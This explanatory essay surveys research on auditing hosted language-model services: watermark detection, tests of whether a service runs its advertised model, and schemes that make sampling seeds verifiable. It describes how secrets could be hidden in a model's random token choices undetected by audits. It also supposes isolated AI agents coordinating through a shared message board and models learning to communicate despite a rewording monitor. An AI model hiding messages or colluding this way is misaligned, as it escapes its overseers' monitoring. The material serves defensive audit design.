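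Customers have found it hard to learn which text carries the watermark. Google's announcement, as reported in Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024), covered the Gemini app and website but left unclear whether text from Gemini's programming interface (API) was also watermarked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small game asked about this because EU law requires machine-readable marking of AI-generated text. The first person to reply said that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. After checking with the team, the same person posted a correction saying that API text did have a watermark.

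Other developers asked when this had started and how they could verify it. A later reply said that Google doesn't publish activation dates for each model and that no public tool can check text from the hosted API. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page likewise offers a public detector only for images, video and audio. Forum replies aren't official documentation, but the exchange shows how much customers rely on what the provider tells them, even about a signal it has no reason to hide.

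A watermark also complicates a replay check, because the auditor's copy of the model has to make the same keyed choices as the service. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the verification server would therefore need any private watermark key. Without it, the auditor would see mismatches throughout text the service had generated honestly.

### Whether outsiders can detect a watermark

Several watermark designs aim to preserve the model's probabilities, and their inventors often called them undetectable for that reason. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested this claim using only prompts and responses. They built a separate test for each of three common types of watermark.

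One type of hidden signal favours certain tokens depending on the few tokens just before them. To look for it, the tester asks the model to finish a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The tester varies the characters immediately before the choice and, separately, the words further back. A model without this signal may still choose one fruit more often than the others, but its preference shouldn't depend strongly on those characters. The whole test cost less than $3 at late-2024 prices.

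Another type reuses a fixed list of random numbers, starting each response at a random place in the list. With the same prompt and settings, the same starting place always gives the same response, so a list with K places allows at most K different responses. The expected number of different responses in n attempts is

> K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

1,000 attempts should give about 251 different responses if K is 256, and about 791 if K is 2,048. An unwatermarked model asked to continue a story will normally give 1,000 different responses if they are long enough, so the repetition reveals the watermark.

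The remaining type switches the watermark off when the current context has appeared recently. The tester asks the service to choose between two fruits, first in a context it has just processed and then in new ones, and checks whether the frequencies of the answers differ.

In the main experiments, each test typically gave a positive result only for the type of watermark it was designed to detect. The designs that supposedly preserved the model's probabilities were detectable because they used practical shortcuts, such as reusing random numbers. Such shortcuts can leave patterns that a tester can find by comparing many responses, even if the probabilities are preserved within each one.

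Gloaguen and colleagues tried all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no evidence of a watermark. The smallest of the nine p-values was 0.135, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. After Google released SynthID-Text, the researchers added it to an open model, Gemma-7B, and their first test detected it reliably. The same test found nothing in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which was consistent with Google's statements at the time. They did not test the Gemini website, where the watermark was supposed to be in use, because they would have had to collect responses by hand.

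These negative results are now old, and they cover only known types of watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues say their tests might miss an entirely new design. They name the scheme by Christ and colleagues as a promising starting point for one, though it generates text too slowly to be practical. They also tried marking text only where the preceding words were unpredictable enough. This made the watermark harder for the key holder to detect, but the outsiders' test lost power even faster.

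### Testing whether a service runs the model it claims

Other auditors look for any difference between a service and the model it advertises, without assuming a particular cause. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect responses to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy. They measure the similarity of two responses by counting the positions where both have the same token or character, and then calculate

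> distance = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose trusted responses match one another at 30% of positions, the service's responses match one another at 34%, and a trusted response matches one from the service at 28%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. The auditor then compares this with the distances that arise by chance between two sets of trusted responses.

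With about 10 responses to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The watermark in this experiment changes the model's probabilities. The test could also detect light fine-tuning, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts. An outside auditor might therefore notice a model retrained to leak secrets, but ordinary fine-tuning would look much the same.

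In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models offered by nine companies. They flagged 11 as different from the weights that Meta had released. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its responses also looked less varied, which could have several innocent explanations. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any changes that would affect the output. (Liang is a co-founder of one of those two, Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this.)

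A provider might notice the same question arriving ten times and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by asking the service each question only once. The auditor has a trusted copy of the model answer the same question 100 times, then scores every response by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its words tend to be. If the service runs the right model, its response's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 100. Over many prompts, too many scores near the top or bottom suggest a different model.

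Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent some requests to an altered model. They averaged the detection rate over every possible share of diverted requests, from none to all. Both tests could make 100 calls to the service:

| Change | Rank test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama compressed to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral compressed to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
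| Llama compressed to 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

An unaltered model should score about 0.05, because the tests allow false alarms 5% of the time. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit compression of Gemma or Mistral, even though the compression slightly changes every probability.

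Zhu and colleagues also ran the rank test and Gao and colleagues' test on live services. With both tests, they found that Llama-3.2-3B differed from the trusted copy at two providers, Nebius and Novita. The results differed for Mistral on Hugging Face's service, which Gao and colleagues' test flagged every time and the rank test seldom flagged. This difference was caused by a missing space at the start of each response. When the researchers restored the space, the detection rate of Gao and colleagues' test fell from 100% to 21%.

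Both tests check whether the service's responses come from the same distribution as the trusted copy's, so they would not detect a hidden message that preserves the model's probabilities. Collecting more responses would not help, because that only makes the tests better at finding small differences in frequency, and here there are none. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 audits of such a service would produce about five alarms, the same as 100 audits of an honest one.

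Both tests also need a trusted copy of the model to check a service against the original weights, so customers of closed models can't use them for this. They could use Gao and colleagues' test to compare a service with its own earlier responses, but the test would miss a signal that was already present in those responses.

### Faults that look suspicious

Honest services can also give varying answers at temperature zero. The Qwen model that gave 80 different responses in 1,000 runs made no random draws, and its responses differed only because of numerical noise. An auditor who expected identical answers would have had many differences to investigate, none of which carried a hidden signal.

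Fixing the seed doesn't solve this problem for outsiders. Rinberg and colleagues built a tree from GPT-4o mini's responses to one prompt and seed. About 5% of the points in it had two continuations, and about 0.2% had more, occasionally around five. Their simplified example of a replay check assumes that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens. If the share were 5%, an intruder could leak about 0.05 bits per token, enough for a 256-bit key in about 5,100 tokens. This comparison is rough, because it comes from a single prompt and points in the tree aren't the same as positions in a typical response.

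This experiment was possible because OpenAI let customers set the seed. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that providers stop allowing this and stop revealing token probabilities, to make theft harder. That may be sensible, but it would also take away two of outside auditors' few tools.

The same model can also give noticeably different results when different companies run it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, tested other companies' versions of the model. It compared how the versions used external tools, such as search or a calculator, and some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. This measure is crude, and a low score is not evidence of a hidden message.

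Karvonen and colleagues describe the most relevant fault, a bug in Anthropic's own sampling that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Users could see these errors, so a signal designed to leave the text looking normal could presumably go undetected for much longer.

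An anomaly is weak evidence of a covert signal because ordinary faults are common. Compression, software errors and undisclosed settings are each more likely than a covert signal to explain why 11 Llama versions failed Gao and colleagues' test.

### The search for a real case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using the random draw of a live AI service to carry a covert message. *NEST* cites a 2025 report of attempted hidden communication between AI systems, but that isn't an example of this, because a model doesn't normally control the draw. SynthID-Text uses the draw, but Google announced it, so it isn't covert.

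AI agents could also coordinate without permission and without any hidden signal in their sampling. For example, agents that an operator meant to keep isolated from one another might find a message board they can all read and write to, and use it to plan together.

A replay check would not prevent this, because every token would match if each agent's words followed from its input and seed. The isolation between the agents would have failed, and operators could detect that by monitoring where the agents can send and read messages. Intruders and misbehaving agents have little reason to use a slow, complicated channel while an ordinary one is open. This may partly explain why nobody has reported a covert sampling channel, and it could change as operators close the easier routes.

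How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real channel would be to come to light. If p is the probability that one exists before considering the lack of reports, and d is the chance that an existing one would have become public, the probability afterwards is

> p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose the prior probability of a hidden signal, p, is 10%. If the chance that someone would have found and reported it, d, is 90%, the lack of reports reduces the probability to about 1%. If d is only 5%, the probability stays at about 9.5%. These numbers are illustrations, but the lower value of d is more realistic for a carefully hidden signal. Most published audits of live services used only the text, or the text and a copy of the model, and the proofs show that such audits can miss a well-made signal however much data they collect. A provider that replayed its own traffic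 would have a better chance of finding one, but it might not publish the result.

The lack of reports is better evidence against crude leaks than against subtle ones. Text that differed greatly from a model's normal output might show up in tests that researchers already run, and customers would soon complain about gibberish.

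## Prototypes that make the randomness itself checkable

A replay check takes the seed as given. Karvonen and colleagues define a test whose specification includes the seed, the model's weights and the temperature, so a provider that picks a seed for a hidden purpose still passes.

The number of responses that would pass the check limits how much this could leak. If the server may use any 64-bit seed, up to 2⁶⁴ responses to a prompt could pass, so each response can carry at most 64 bits. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take at least four responses. In June 2026, *Steganography Without Modification* reported a similar hidden channel in the seeds of standard inference software.

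This is the danger of choice again, and the remedies either take the choice away from the server or share it with somebody else.

### Software that always gives the same result

A server with no control over the seed can still choose between tokens when numerical noise could explain more than one. Deterministic software removes that noise. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical responses from Qwen3-8B in 2025, but its software handled about 61.5% less text per second. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, later reduced the loss in speed to about 34%.

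One request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down all the others in its batch. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's throughput fell by 56% when just one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use slower routines. The paper suggests this is why operators were using deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification in early 2026.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method. The slower routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. CoRun keeps the fast routines and holds the batch size constant by processing each prompt alone and then filling empty places in the batch with dummy requests. With 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with the slower routines. CoRun also ties the random numbers to the request, so a request's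 place in the batch doesn't affect its draws. The guarantee doesn't cover different chips, software versions or number formats.

Existing deterministic modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference strictly: if two requests have the same prompt and the same starting sampler state, their logits must match to the last bit at every position, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, each with two versions of the attention routine. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some of them. The table shows how often the Gemma logits matched exactly:

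| Software | Different batches | Prompt split into different pieces | Reading a response instead of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| vLLM, Triton | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 70% | 78% | 1% |
| SGLang, Triton | 86% | 78% | 1% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most to an auditor because a replay check saves time by reading the finished response instead of generating it again. If reading and generating produce different logits, the auditor has to regenerate the response token by token or keep tolerating small differences.

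Vosti, the researchers' program, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and computer-checked proofs cover its main parts. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than SGLang's.

None of this shows where the seed came from. The definition of deterministic inference treats the sampler's starting state as an input, so a server could choose its seeds deliberately and still meet the definition.

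### Seeds that no single party chooses

The simplest way to stop a provider from choosing the seed is to let the customer choose it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers accept a seed with each request and publish how their software turns it into random numbers. This is a good defence against a dishonest provider. Rinberg and colleagues, who are concerned about an intruder instead, recommend the opposite, because the intruder's accomplice could pose as a customer and would then know the seed.

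A provider could instead *commit* to its seeds in advance by publishing a hash of each seed combined with random padding. The hash reveals nothing about the seed but prevents the provider from substituting another one later. The provider therefore could not adapt its seeds to prompts or secrets it learned after committing. But it could still have chosen the seeds for a purpose, because the commitment proves only that it chose them before publishing the hash.

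Combining the two methods works better. Cryptographers have long used this procedure to toss a coin between people who don't trust each other:

1. The provider picks a number and sends the customer a commitment to it.
2. The customer replies with another number.
3. The provider adds the two numbers and uses the result as the seed.
4. The provider later opens the commitment, so that an auditor can check the sum.

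Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 9 and the sum wraps around after 9. If the provider commits to 7 and the customer sends 5, the seed is 2. If either party picks its number at random, all ten seeds are equally likely, whatever the other party picked. The provider must commit first, because if it saw the 5 before picking its own number, it could produce any seed it liked.

The exchange requires little more than a hash and two short messages. It fails if the provider and the customer are working together. For it to work against an intruder with an accomplice, the provider's number must come from a machine the intruder doesn't control.

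A dishonest provider also learns the seed before anyone else, and could pretend the request failed and start again. If it can choose among eight attempts, the limit on hidden information rises from zero to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per response. An auditor should therefore log failed requests and investigate if there are too many.

### Verifiable random functions

With a *verifiable random function*, the customer doesn't have to supply a number. The provider holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the secret key gives exactly one random-looking output, together with a proof that anyone can check using the public key. An AI service could use the request number as the input and the output as the seed. Once the input is fixed, the provider can't choose the seed, and outsiders can't predict it.

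*Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) explains the weakness of this method. Publishing the public key fixes the output for every possible input, so anyone who holds the secret key can calculate outputs in advance. If the key holder can also influence the input, they can privately try many inputs and submit the one with the best result, which cryptographers call *grinding*. The guarantee also fails if the key holder works with the person who chooses the input.

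The choice of input is therefore crucial for an AI service. If the input included the customer's prompt, an intruder who had the key could evade the guarantee with help from an accomplice posing as a customer. A plain counter would be safer because an auditor could notice a skipped number.

### Public beacons and quantum computers

A *randomness beacon* publishes a new random value at regular intervals for anyone to use. The drand network, for example, publishes one every three seconds. Its members compute each value jointly, and nobody can predict or change it unless enough of them collude.

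Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use the drand beacon for a related problem, in which the owner of a private set of test questions wants to show auditors a sample without being suspected of picking the best ones. The owner commits to all the questions, and several independent servers record when the commitment arrived. A beacon value published two rounds later then determines which questions the owner must reveal. The selection is fair if the beacon is sound and at least one of the required servers is honest.

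An AI provider could follow the same order by first committing to the request and its own secret number, then combining that number with a later beacon value. With drand, waiting until the second round would delay the first word by three to six seconds. Using a recent value would avoid the delay, but the provider would then know that value before committing.

The secret number matters because the beacon's values are public. If the beacon alone set the seed, an intruder's accomplice would also know the seed, and the tighter leak limits that Rinberg and colleagues proved would no longer apply.

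An owner who can secretly repeat the draw can undermine even a perfect beacon. Suppose ten of 1,000 test questions are bad and an audit samples 100 of them. An honest draw misses all ten about 35% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an owner who secretly makes five draws has an 88% chance of getting at least one that misses them all. To prevent this, their protocol allows only one commitment under each agreed name, and an owner who abandons a draw fails the audit. An equally strict rule for an AI service would treat every unanswered request as a failure, which would penalize an honest provider whose servers sometimes crash.

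Yeoh and colleagues object that a beacon's users can't tell whether a value is fresh if all the members are corrupt. Their own protocol gets its randomness from a quantum computer. (It supplies random numbers in general and is not a method of choosing tokens.) The latest block of a blockchain determines a set of quantum circuits. The computer's operator runs them and posts the results before a deadline. A verifier then calculates a score:

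> score = N × (average probability of the returned results) − 1

where N is the number of possible results of a circuit. Guessing gives an average probability of about 1/N and a score near 0. An ideal quantum computer returns the likelier results more often, which gives an average of about 2/N and a score near 1. An ordinary computer could get a high score by simulating the circuits, but the deadline should be too short for that.

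This protects users even if the operator colludes with others, but verification takes a lot of computation and the proof relies on assumptions about how hard the circuits are to simulate. An AI service would rarely need it, because the exchange of numbers between provider and customer already gives a random seed if either of them is honest.

### Re-randomising messages on the way out

In 2015, the cryptographers Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the *reverse firewall*, a way to stop leaks without checking the sender's randomness. This machine sits between a possibly compromised computer and the outside world. It adds its own randomness to each outgoing message, which destroys any signal in the sender's random choices.

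This works well for some types of encryption, such as ElGamal. In its elliptic-curve version, P is a public point and K is the recipient's public key. To encrypt a message M, the sender picks a random number r and sends two points:

> rP and M + rK

The firewall picks its own random number s and adds sP to the first point and sK to the second:

> (r + s)P and M + (r + s)K

The result is still a valid encryption of M, so the recipient notices nothing. But r + s is random whatever r was, so any message hidden in the choice of r is lost. The firewall needs only public information and cannot read M.

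Ordinary text has no such formula. No known simple operation turns one possible answer to a question into a random choice among all the possible answers, with the right probabilities. A firewall could replace some words with synonyms, but names, figures and computer code often have to stay the same, and these can still carry a signal. In experiments by Dineen and colleagues, pairs of models learned to communicate even though another model reworded every message.

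The firewall could run the language model itself with fresh random numbers, but then it would not need the server's response. A replay check would take less compute.

A better design might have the server send its logits to a separate machine that samples each token. The server would then make no random choices that could hide a signal. It could still send false logits, so someone would have to check the model's calculations.

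### Proofs that the server did the right calculation

Checking those calculations by replay requires the model's weights, which companies with closed models keep secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* instead lets a provider prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing secret inputs such as the weights.

Generating a proof takes a great deal of time and memory. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports that proving one pass through the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B on a single input token took 2,646 seconds, the 44 minutes per token mentioned earlier, on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. Checking the proof took another 100 seconds. At that rate, a 500-token response would take about 15 days. That estimate is probably too high, because proving time depends much more on the size of the model than on the length of the text. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports that doubling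 the text from 8 to 16 tokens on a smaller model raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds.

These proofs cover the model's calculations but not the random draw. The basic operations in *ZKTorch* include finding the highest score, but none draws a token at random. *NanoZK* (2026) proves the model's calculations one layer at a time, from the input to the final scores.

Spot checks need less computing. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which other computers read the finished response and compare the model's internal numbers with those the server reported. Six of the ten authors are affiliated with the company Gradient. The paper puts the computing needed for a check at about 1% of that needed to write the response. This looks optimistic, because the paper's formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and response, which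 gives 1% only if the response is 99 times as long as the prompt. The relative speeds that Karvonen and colleagues give for reading and writing suggest 20% to 33%.

VeriLLM uses verifiable random functions to choose the checkers and the positions they examine, but not to choose the seeds for the tokens. Like the fingerprints that Karvonen and colleagues tested, its comparison of internal numbers covers only the model's calculations, not the random draw that picks each token.

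Lim and Yong divide the calculation into chunks. The server commits to the values that pass between them, and then has to prove only some of the chunks. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the server proved the first and last chunks and three of the other 161, chosen at random. If one of those 161 was false, the chance of checking it was

> 3 / 161 ≈ 1.9%

so it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of finding it. The proof took 21 minutes and the check 46 seconds. The whole run took about 19 hours. Preparing the model, which has to happen only once, took more than five of them. The inference itself took almost 14, mostly because the model had to run in a slow, whole-number version. For a smaller model, that version chose the same top token as the original only about 85% of the time.

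The random selection has to come from outside the server, for example from a beacon. Otherwise, the server could keep making new commitments until the selection missed the false chunk. With only 1.9% coverage, it would succeed on the first attempt 98% of the time.

Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which funded the research and intends to use the protocol in its own network, so they have a commercial interest in its adoption. They disclose this and are unusually frank about their work's limits. Their prototype always chooses the token with the highest score, so it has no random draw to verify. This removes the seed problem but makes the text blander.

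*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does cover the random draw of tokens. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, its sampling rule and a secret sampling key. For every request, the customer sends a random number and the server supplies another. The key and these two numbers determine the random numbers used to choose the tokens. The provider then proves that a random selection of calculations and tokens is correct. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing the proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and checking it took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor.

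The design is meant to catch providers that cut costs, and it is much too lenient to stop hidden messages. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive and would still allow up to 49 altered tokens in a 500-token response. Song explicitly states that catching small changes to the draw is not one of the design's goals.

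Song also excludes a server that tries many values for its own random number. The server can do this because it picks its number after receiving the customer's. If it had to commit to its number first, as in the coin toss, it could influence the draw only by abandoning requests, which an auditor could count.
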